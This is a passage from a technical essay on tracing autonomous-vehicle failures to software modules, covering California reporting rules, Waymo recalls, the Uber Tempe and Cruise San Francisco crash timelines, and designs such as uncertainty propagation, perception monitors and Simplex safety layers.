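California dropped the disengagement lists when it adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that the lists did not provide meaningful safety insights. It says the old requirement covered any deactivation, even a precautionary or routine one. In its 2020 paper, Waymo had interpreted California's definition more narrowly, as covering only certain safety-relevant disengagements.

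If the regulator and a major tester understood the rule differently, comparisons of disengagement rates between companies are doubtful. *Reliability Analysis* found about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles for Waymo and about 0.6 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. Some of that sixfold gap may exist because the companies counted different events as disengagements.

Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a "system failure". The California DMV uses this term for a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. That is closer to a fault or an error than to a system failure in the sense of a wrong outcome on the road. Supporters of the change argued that it would avoid overreporting of routine events unrelated to safety, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025).

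The new report might help with attribution, because a company has to decide that something malfunctioned before it files one. But this requirement could also keep some cascades out of the record. If several delays, each acceptable on its own, add up to a late stop and the test driver hits the brake, the company could reasonably conclude that nothing malfunctioned. Under the old definition, the company had to report this takeover because safety required it.

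According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the rules also add data on cars that get stuck, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the exact duties depend on the permit type and whether the car needs a driver. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the company has 72 hours to respond. All of these records describe the behavior of the whole car.

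### Bug reports and the place of the fix

Bug reports seem more promising because the fix identifies exact lines of code. Seegers and colleagues draw on two studies of such reports. Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, in components from perception to control, into 13 root causes. Timperley and colleagues studied 221 bugs in seven systems built on ROS and found that failures often involved several communicating components even when the fix changed only one file.

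Suppose, for example, that the tracker publishes speeds in kilometers per hour and the prediction module reads them as meters per second. A car traveling at 36 km/h, which is 10 meters per second, then appears to be moving at 36 meters per second. A programmer can fix this by converting the number in either module, so the fix may change only one file even though the cause was a mismatch between two.

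*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* separates debugging into locating a fault, explaining how it leads to the failure, and repairing it. A repair usually counts as successful if the test that failed now passes, even if the error began outside the repaired part of the software. The study also warns that automated repairs can fit the available tests too closely and cause new faults in other scenarios.

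Programmers may also fix a bug wherever the change is quickest. A detector that misses people in dark coats may need new training data and weeks of retraining, while a rule that slows the car near crossings might take an afternoon. If they add the rule, the repository will record a planning fix for a perception fault. Even if they retrain the detector, the public record may show only a new file of network weights. This could be one reason seven of the eight real Apollo bugs that Wan and colleagues used were in planning.

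Research that uses past fixes as the right answer, as Seegers and colleagues' tests did, inherits this problem.

Finding the fault is also harder than in ordinary software. One common technique ranks pieces of code by how much more often they run in failed tests than in successful ones. But in driving software, each module runs many times per test, and the mapping study notes that it is hard to tell which of those runs were correct.

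Bug repositories would not supply the error rates in the failure-rate sum even if they recorded every cause perfectly, because they don't record how far anyone drove with each bug. A bug that produces an error on every trip counts the same as one that produces an error once a year.

### Crash reports and the comparison with human drivers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Each report includes a short narrative and details such as the place, speed, weather and injuries, but has no field for the module that made the error.

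On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and sent the required report five days later. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported that the injuries were minor. Three explanations could fit this description: the detector reported the child late, the planner chose too high a speed for a school street at drop-off time, or no car could have stopped in time. NHTSA opened an investigation.

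Crash data are more informative in bulk. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). For a safety case whose main claim is about injuries per mile, this is far more direct evidence than any test of a single module.

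But the crash record covers the whole car, so it doesn't show how much each module contributes, as with the two invented stacks that crashed equally often. If a cautious planner is making up for a weak detector, for example, a bolder planner would be much riskier than the record suggests.

The result is also an average over the roads Waymo drove on and the software it ran at the time. A new release can change the car's behavior within weeks, so 270 million past miles don't show how the next version will drive. That distance is also too short for a precise comparison of deaths. At the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about three.

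This comparison omits errors that don't cause collisions, including the one described in the most revealing public account of a cascade in Waymo's software.

### The school bus recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove past the extended stop arm.

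Waymo filed a recall covering the software in 3,067 vehicles on December 10. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that Waymo filled in, gives an unusually clear sequence:

1. The software already had a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. A release of August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do.
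3. With the new method, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Waymo addressed what first looks like a prediction fault by changing the software's priorities, so that it no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying put for a school bus. According to the filing, the behavior hadn't appeared before the new prediction method, so going back to the old method should also have stopped it. Correcting either part would prevent the failure, so counterfactual replay would implicate both.

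The filing doesn't establish that the new predictions were wrong, either, and they may have been more accurate than the old ones. A car stopped in front of a bus may really be in the bus's way, but the car still has to wait. In that case the prediction module made no error, and the fault was in a priority rule that had done no visible harm while the old predictions rarely triggered it. Wu and colleagues showed how an improved depth model could worsen the detectors that relied on it, and something similar may have happened here. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without the predictions themselves.

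Waymo left the cause field on the recall form blank and named the component only as "5th Generation ADS software" (ADS stands for automated driving system). The public recall listing, reposted as *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), puts the recall under "Electrical System", so a researcher counting recalls by component would record it as an electrical problem.

According to the filing, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the pattern. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions between September 25 and November 14. NHTSA put Waymo's pace that fall at 2 million miles a week, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A rate per encounter with a stopped bus would be more useful, but the filing doesn't give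 the number of encounters.

### Whether the fix worked

Waymo finished installing the new software on November 17, 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November after the update. In a November 24 email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA mentioned 19 incidents documented by the district and asked whether Waymo had an appropriate fix.

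A later incident shows why further violations don't necessarily mean that the original fault was still there. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle going its way to stop for a school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

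The account contains nothing about the car trying to get out of the bus's way. A human assistant supplied a wrong input, and no later step in the software masked it. It is unclear why the car requested help. Perception may have had low confidence about the lights, in which case the cascade began before the assistant answered. Either way, changing the priorities in November could not have corrected the assistant's answer. A count of buses passed would still group this event with those of September.

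On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said it did so because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed its software fix. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March.

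"Most" is hard to interpret without the totals and dates. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix. Nearly a year, including perhaps 40 weeks of school, passed between the fix and the query. The table gives two invented cases, which assume that NHTSA counted incidents over both periods.

| | Fix removes most incidents | Fix does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
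| Incidents in 9 weeks before | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents in 40 school weeks after | 11 | 44 |
| Change in weekly rate | Down 75% | None |
| Share of incidents after the fix | 52% | 81% |

In both cases, most incidents come after the fix. A growing fleet would add to the later incidents even if each car had become safer. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met stopped buses and which chain of errors led to each violation. It can demand records from Waymo, as it did during the earlier investigation in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but outsiders may never see them.

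### What other recall filings reveal

Waymo's February 2024 recall is easier to interpret. Two months earlier, two of its cars in Phoenix had hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward and at an angle across two lanes. In its filing, Waymo described a prediction error in which the software misjudged where the towed pickup would go.

An outsider can infer from this that the software had detected the pickup, because it could not have predicted the motion of an object it had not detected. The error could still have begun earlier, for example if the tracker treated the pickup as a separate vehicle driving in the direction it faced. The planner may also have contributed by continuing to rely on a forecast that the pickup's movement contradicted. The two collisions also show that a fault in shared software can lead to more than one crash, since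 the second car had no protection from the error that had just affected the first.

A few words in a recall filing can affect which module readers blame. The 2024 filing described a wrong prediction, while the school bus filing described a new way of making predictions. Someone reading the second filing quickly could easily blame the same module.

Newer filings give even less information. In July 2026, Waymo recalled software over its behavior in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) leaves the field for the cause blank and lists the whole driving system as the component. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), about flooded roads, does the same, but its description of the defect hints at the cause. On faster roads, the car may slow without stopping after it detects a flooded lane that it may not be able to cross.

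This suggests that the perception module detected the water, so the error may have been in planning. It may also have been in perception, if the module reported the water with low confidence or underestimated its depth. Slowing down could then have been the planner's correct response.

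## Two crash investigations: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Recall filings contain at most a few sentences about how a failure began. Two crashes are much better documented, because investigators obtained the cars' data and published what the software had computed in the seconds before impact. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street.

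### Tempe, second by second

At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Uber's software predicted each object's path from its past positions (its tracking history) and from a goal that depended on its class. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and treated it as new. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

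| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path | Plan and braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar | None | No response |
| 5.2 | Other | None (first lidar detection) | Stays still | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Dropped | Stays still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Kept | Along the lane to the SUV's left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Dropped at each change | Switches between staying still and the left lane | Slowdown planned for a right turn ahead |
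| 2.6 | Bicycle | Dropped | Stays still | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Kept | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Dropped | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane | Steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Dropped | Along the SUV's lane | Too late to steer; software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Kept | Along the SUV's lane | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |

A few consecutive positions are enough to show that a person is moving steadily across a road. The sensors detected the woman repeatedly, but each time the software gave her a new label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without those positions to show her motion, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was, and that prediction did not call for braking while she was still in another lane.

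The lost history is only part of the explanation. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software kept the history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. About a second of sideways movement did not outweigh the goal the software gave bicycles.

The timeline suggests that both perception and prediction contributed to the failure. Perception produced the changing labels, but the goals and the rule that discarded the history were part of prediction.

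The SUV slowed from 45 to 39 mph before it hit the woman, mostly to prepare for a right turn. The speed record alone would have made it look as if the software had reacted to her.

### The second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, hard braking was the only response left. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second to prevent violent braking for false alarms, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the software could check the hazard again and the operator could take over, but it didn't alert her when the second began.

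After that one second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Its design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe.

The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Apart from the wrong labels and forecasts, it worked as Uber had designed it to. Testing each module against its specification might therefore have found nothing wrong with the rules on tracking history and braking.

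### Five things that might have prevented the crash

By a rough calculation from the published speeds, the software would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact for the car to stop short of the woman within the software's own braking limits. Better labels or forecasts would have had to come before then for the car to stop in time.

A stable label would probably have helped only if it was correct. With a steady "other", the software would have kept predicting that she would stand still. When the label did stay at "bicycle" for a full second, the software predicted the wrong lane. With a steady "pedestrian", it might have predicted the crossing from her measured speed, although it assigned no goal to people crossing outside a crosswalk.

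The published facts don't settle whether keeping the history across changes of label would have been enough. Uber made this change after the crash and simulated the same situation with its software of September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. But because the new version got the label right, the simulation hardly tested what a longer history would do for a mislabeled object. Uber had also added a goal for pedestrians who cross midblock and removed action suppression, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions other changes, so the result doesn't show which change prevented the collision in the simulation.

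Removing action suppression alone would have made little difference. The SUV was about 22 meters from the woman when the suppression began. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 meters per second squared, which was possible on that road but above the software's limit of 7. Without the suppression, the software would only have planned its gradual slowdown one second earlier.

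Uber would also have had to allow hard braking when it could soften the impact but not prevent it. Under the existing limits, that would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to somewhere between 30 and 35 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving, might well have saved the pedestrian. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, braking began 1.4 seconds before the moment of the real impact and slowed the car enough for her to walk clear.

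Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the SUV was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But in a separate track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it, which supports the simulation's result. Leaving the system on would have taken some engineering, however, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash.

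The evidence is strongest for an attentive operator. The NTSB estimated that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to react. That estimate may be too low, because it appears to subtract the whole 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time to impact, although a braking car travels only half as far in that time as one at constant speed. The operator had looked down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a video.

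### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

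NTSB left labels, tracking history and action suppression out of its probable cause statement. It discussed them elsewhere in its report, where it concluded that Uber did not adequately manage the known limits of its software. NTSB expected experimental software to fail, so it asked what should have protected people when it did. That is a sensible way to judge a test program, but a safety case for a car without an operator can't rely on an operator for protection. If the same chain of errors caused a crash in such a car, investigators would have to name a different probable cause.

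### San Francisco: the first impact

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyze the crash and published a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the analysis's scattered timelines into one. The following table adapts that merged timeline. Negative times are before the robotaxi hit the woman.

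| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman enters the crosswalk and crosses the robotaxi's lane | Rises from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan point to a collision | Still rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses its track of her; later detections are intermittent | About 17.6 mph |
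| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her; the software records a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | Falling |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

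At first, the software correctly predicted that the woman would be out of the robotaxi's lane by the time it arrived. Koopman criticizes the planner for accelerating toward her based on that forecast. He points out that California law requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and argues that a slower car would have had more time to respond to a surprise. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 13.5 mph the robotaxi would have needed about half the braking distance it needed at 18.4 mph.

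The first gap in the software's reasoning came when the woman stopped in front of the Nissan. The planner checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but he replies that a car knocking a pedestrian into the next lane is quite foreseeable.

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, because the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, since people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

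Koopman objects that Exponent sometimes judges the car as a highly capable robot and sometimes as a human driver. In a safety case, a claim that the car is as safe as a human driver may still hold despite this first impact, but a claim based on faster reactions is harder to defend, because the software took about half a second to send a braking command after the pedestrian landed in the lane.

### San Francisco: the pullover

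When the robotaxi hit something, its collision detection software worked out where the impact was from the position of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was on the ground, so close to the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They could detect only one raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

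The robotaxi should have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, whereas a side impact called for stopping in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabeled lane edge in its map led the software to reject the spot, so it drove on.

The dragging therefore required two errors. By Exponent's account, the car would apparently have stayed where it was if the software had recorded a frontal impact or if the map had been right. Even so, Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. This ranking is defensible, because a correct map would have helped only if the car was already in the outermost lane.

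The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped after 20 because the woman's body made one rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction. So a check for mechanical problems limited the harm from a perception error that it was not designed to detect. A side camera had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them.

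Staff at Cruise's remote assistance center had no chance to intervene. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and it was already pulling over by the time they connected. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that a car that may have hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before it moves. Under that rule, the wrong impact location and the map error would not have led to the dragging, provided the staff recognized what had happened.

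### Recall 23E-086

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on November 2, covered 950 copies of the driving system. Unlike Waymo's later filings, it names a module, the "Collision Detection Subsystem", and describes how the software could choose to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the module and stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on October 2.

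That is close to a counterfactual replay of one module, but it concerns only the dragging. The robotaxi would still have hit the woman. The filing doesn't mention the map error.

### How the two cascades compare

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First clear error | Perception labeled a pedestrian as a vehicle | The planner did not consider a collision between two other road users |
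| Later module that followed its design on wrong input | The planner kept to its lane because the forecasts put the woman elsewhere | The post-collision software pulled over, as designed for a side impact |
| Main technical remedy | Changes to prediction and braking; Volvo's emergency braking left on | An update to collision detection |

The choice of first error in San Francisco is debatable. Someone who cares mainly about the dragging could start with the lost track, while Koopman would start with the acceleration toward the crosswalk.

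Labeling errors mattered in Tempe because the forecast depended on the labels. In San Francisco, perception also had trouble labeling the woman, but Cruise had designed the post-collision software to treat every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. According to Exponent, this design masked the labeling error, but it did not protect against an error in her position.

In both cases, a feature meant to prevent a common nuisance made a rare situation worse. Uber held back braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Cruise had its cars pull over after some collisions to reduce risk and keep traffic moving, and Koopman suspects that public complaints about stranded robotaxis influenced that choice. Removing these features might have led to more needless hard braking and more blocked streets, so developers need to know how often both the nuisances and the rare situations happen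 before they can judge the tradeoff.

### How common such cascades are

The two investigations show in detail how errors passed through several modules and led to injuries on real roads. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators chose both cases for their outcome.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally encountered people crossing midblock. The software may have switched an object's label on many of those trips without causing harm. Uber's earlier crashes and incidents also gave little warning, because in 33 of the 37, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

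Cruise reviewed past driving data, ran simulations, and estimated that with the old collision detection software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in fall 2025, that would be once every 5 to 50 weeks. The estimate covers only this one way an injury could happen, and little of it is based on the crash itself.

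### The records an investigator needs

Much of what is known about these crashes depends on data that a company could easily have failed to save.

| Record | A question it helps answer |
| --- | --- |
| Each object's class, ID and past positions, including detections the software discarded | Did the forecast have any motion to extend? |
| Forecasts and plans, with the reasons for rejecting alternatives | Did the planner have a reason to brake? |
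| Commands and the car's response to them, timed separately | Did the car fail to brake, or did the software never ask it to? |
| Raw sensor data | Were the woman's legs visible? Would newer software have recognized her? |
| Software version, settings and map | Which braking limits applied, and where was the edge of the lane? |
| Video of the operator, or messages to and from remote staff | Could a person have intervened? |

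The Tempe record was detailed, but because of a short communication delay, NTSB couldn't tell whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator grabbed the wheel.

A short clip may leave out the most important part of a crash. Cruise's robotaxi automatically sent a 3-second video and then a 14-second one to the remote assistance center, and neither showed the dragging. Koopman also found no mention of a systematic procedure for preserving the car's configuration and the communication logs.

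A second recorder that the developer of the driving software doesn't control helps investigators verify what happened. In Tempe, investigators checked Uber's records against speed and braking data stored by Volvo's modules, but they had no similar check for the software's labels and forecasts. For the San Francisco crash, Exponent relied on information from Cruise and noted that it could not guarantee that the information was accurate or complete. Outsiders have even less information, because the public version of Exponent's report leaves out most of the details on how the robotaxi tracked the woman after the Nissan hit her.

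To learn how often cascades like these begin but end without a crash, investigators would need the same records from uneventful trips. With logs from the 50,000 drives in Tempe, for example, they could have counted how many times a pedestrian's label changed, how often the forecast then went wrong, and how often the car still had time to stop.

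## Designs meant to stop errors from spreading

In both crashes, the car had information that could have interrupted the cascade. Uber's sensors repeatedly detected the woman, and one of Cruise's side cameras captured the pedestrian's legs, but the rest of the software made little use of either. Developers try to prevent this by passing along how uncertain each output is, comparing modules with one another while the car drives, adding a simple safety layer beside the complex software, or training the modules together as one network.

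### Passing on the uncertainty

A planner that receives only a forecast path has to treat it as fact. If it also receives the likely size of the error, it can leave more room or wait. Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, built a stack for intersections on this principle. Its tracker estimates the probability that another car will go straight, turn left or turn right, and its prediction module forecasts a path and a covariance for each option. The next step adds the uncertainty in the car's own position and calculates the probability of a collision at the closest approach:

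P = 1 − Φ(d/σ).

Here d is the forecast gap between the two vehicles, σ is the standard deviation of that gap, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If P exceeds 1% for the other driver's most likely option, the car stops short of the forecast path.

Suppose the forecast gap is 2 meters. If the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.5 meters, the probability of a collision is about 0.003% and the car goes ahead. If it is 1 meter, the probability is 2.3% and the car waits, although the forecast path is the same.

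In simulated trials at a four-way intersection without traffic lights, the stack designed by Xu and colleagues had no collisions. A planner that treated forecasts as certain crashed in 36% of trials, and a chance-constrained planner, which builds a limit on collision probability into its search for a path, crashed in 10%. Chance-constrained planners need more clearance as uncertainty grows, and when that clearance exceeds the width of the road, the search finds no path. Xu and colleagues avoid this by calculating the risk first, then giving the planner a rectangle of road in which it can always find a path.

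All of this depends on σ being right. If the true value is 1 meter but the modules report 0.5, the car goes ahead with about 700 times the risk it calculated.

Overstated uncertainty also causes trouble. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that keeps out of the area likely to contain another vehicle. For 95% coverage, that area extends 2.45σ from the vehicle's forecast position, plus room for the vehicles themselves. The 2.45σ margin is 1.2 meters when σ is 0.5 meters, but 3.7 meters, about the width of a lane, when σ is 1.5 meters. In one of the paper's examples, the car swerves hard when the forecasts are badly calibrated, meaning that their stated uncertainty doesn't match their actual errors. With better calibrated forecasts, the same planner keeps the car smoothly in its lane.

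The two prediction modules compared were nearly identical, but one also received class probabilities, such as 55% vehicle and 45% bicycle. A module like that might have handled the changing labels in Tempe better, because it wouldn't have treated a small shift in probability as a new object. On data that included class probabilities, its three-second forecasts had an average error of 0.63 meters, compared with 0.72 meters for the other module, counting the best of five forecasts each time. Shah and colleagues also report better driving in complex simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a planning benchmark. However, nuPlan's data contain no class uncertainty, so the driving tests don't directly measure the benefit of passing it along.

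Developers can use uncertainty inside a trained network as well. In *UncAD* (2025), a network that estimates the uncertainty of its own map had a 17% lower collision rate than an earlier network, VAD, and its planned paths left the drivable area 24% less often. The same change also let the planner choose among several candidate paths, which may explain part of the gain.

Even perfectly calibrated uncertainty can't help with an object missing from the list. The pedestrian in the earlier example scored 0.34, just below the detector's threshold, so the tracker receives neither a detection nor a σ for that pedestrian.

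### Monitors that compare modules

A second detector may reveal the missing pedestrian. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish between detecting a fault, which means noticing that something is wrong, and identifying it, which means working out which part is wrong. (They use "fault" for wrong outputs as well as defects.)

The simplest example has three modules: a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines their lists of obstacles. One test compares the lidar list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the combined one. A test fails if its two lists disagree. The monitor then looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results. If we assume that a test fails whenever either of its lists is wrong, the fault is in the lidar detector when only the first test fails, in the fusion module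 when only the second fails, and in the camera detector when both fail.

| Lidar against camera | Camera against fusion | Smallest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Pass | No fault |
| Fail | Pass | Lidar |
| Pass | Fail | Fusion |
| Fail | Fail | Camera |

If both tests fail, the lidar and fusion modules could both be faulty, and three other combinations would also explain the failures. The monitor identifies the camera as the faulty module because that explanation requires only one fault.

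This reasoning can fail when errors cascade. Suppose the camera detector misses a pedestrian and the fusion module copies the error. Their lists now agree, so the second test passes and the monitor attributes the fault to the lidar, the only module that was right. A third test, comparing lidar with fusion, would add to the apparent evidence against the lidar, because the lidar would also disagree with the copied result.

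Antonante and colleagues consider tests that may pass when both modules are wrong in the same way, and give conditions under which a monitor can identify every fault if no more than κ occur at once. The system must have at least 2κ + 1 possible faults, each fault must appear in at least κ tests, and the tests must overlap enough. A monitor that compares three lists in pairs can therefore identify one wrong list with certainty, but in the cascade above two of the three lists were wrong, and identifying both would require at least five lists.

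Researchers tested several monitors on Apollo's perception software in a simulator. Apollo's camera, lidar and radar detectors and its fusion module each produce a list of objects, which makes six pairs of lists to compare. The researchers checked each pair for missing or phantom objects, positions at least 2.5 meters apart and conflicting labels, for a total of 18 tests. The monitors typically ran in less than 5 milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios they could give enough warning to stop the car before an accident. But if fusion copied a camera error, camera and fusion would disagree with lidar and radar, and a search for the fewest faults that could explain the disagreement would end in a tie. A position error of 0.2 meters, which can grow to 1.2 meters in a forecast, would pass every test.

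They also derive a limit on how often a monitor makes mistakes. With N possible faults and n labeled test samples, the true average number of mistakes per check exceeds the measured average by at most

N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The Apollo setup has 16 possible faults, so 10,000 samples leave a margin of about 0.22 mistakes per check at 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 470 million samples.

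#### Using the order of the modules

A monitor that tracks which modules depend on which can make the source of an error easier to find. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) describes one used on self-driving shuttle buses that run in ordinary traffic in Germany with a safety driver on board. Each module reports a state, such as OK, WARNING or ERROR. If one module reports an error, the monitor switches every module that depends on it to IGNORE, so the operator sees only the likely source.

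The researchers tested this by inducing failures. When a lidar failed without the dependency rule, errors appeared in sensing, localization and perception. With the rule, only sensing showed a lasting error, though localization briefly showed one first. The sensor check measured message rates over a time window and took longer to detect the gap, so anyone who acted on the first alarm would have started with the wrong module.

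If perception develops a fault of its own while a sensor is down, the IGNORE rule hides that fault until someone repairs the sensor. Most of the checks in these tests also looked for missing or late messages, which are easier to notice than a wrong output that arrives on time.

If an alarm shows that a part essential to planning a safe maneuver has failed, the shuttle slows at 1 meter per second squared. Stopping from 20 km/h at that rate takes more than 15 meters, so the alarm has to come early.

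### A simple safety layer beside the complex software

The Simplex design pairs a complex program that drives well with a much simpler one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches control to the simple program when the car approaches an unsafe state. Lui Sha introduced the idea for control software, and he and his colleagues later adapted it to obstacle detection as Perception Simplex. In that version, a safety layer uses a geometric method to find obstacles in the lidar points, and it brakes the car to a full stop if the main software has missed one in the car's path.

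Engineers can prove what the geometric method will detect, which they can't do for a neural network. It finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

kx + b,

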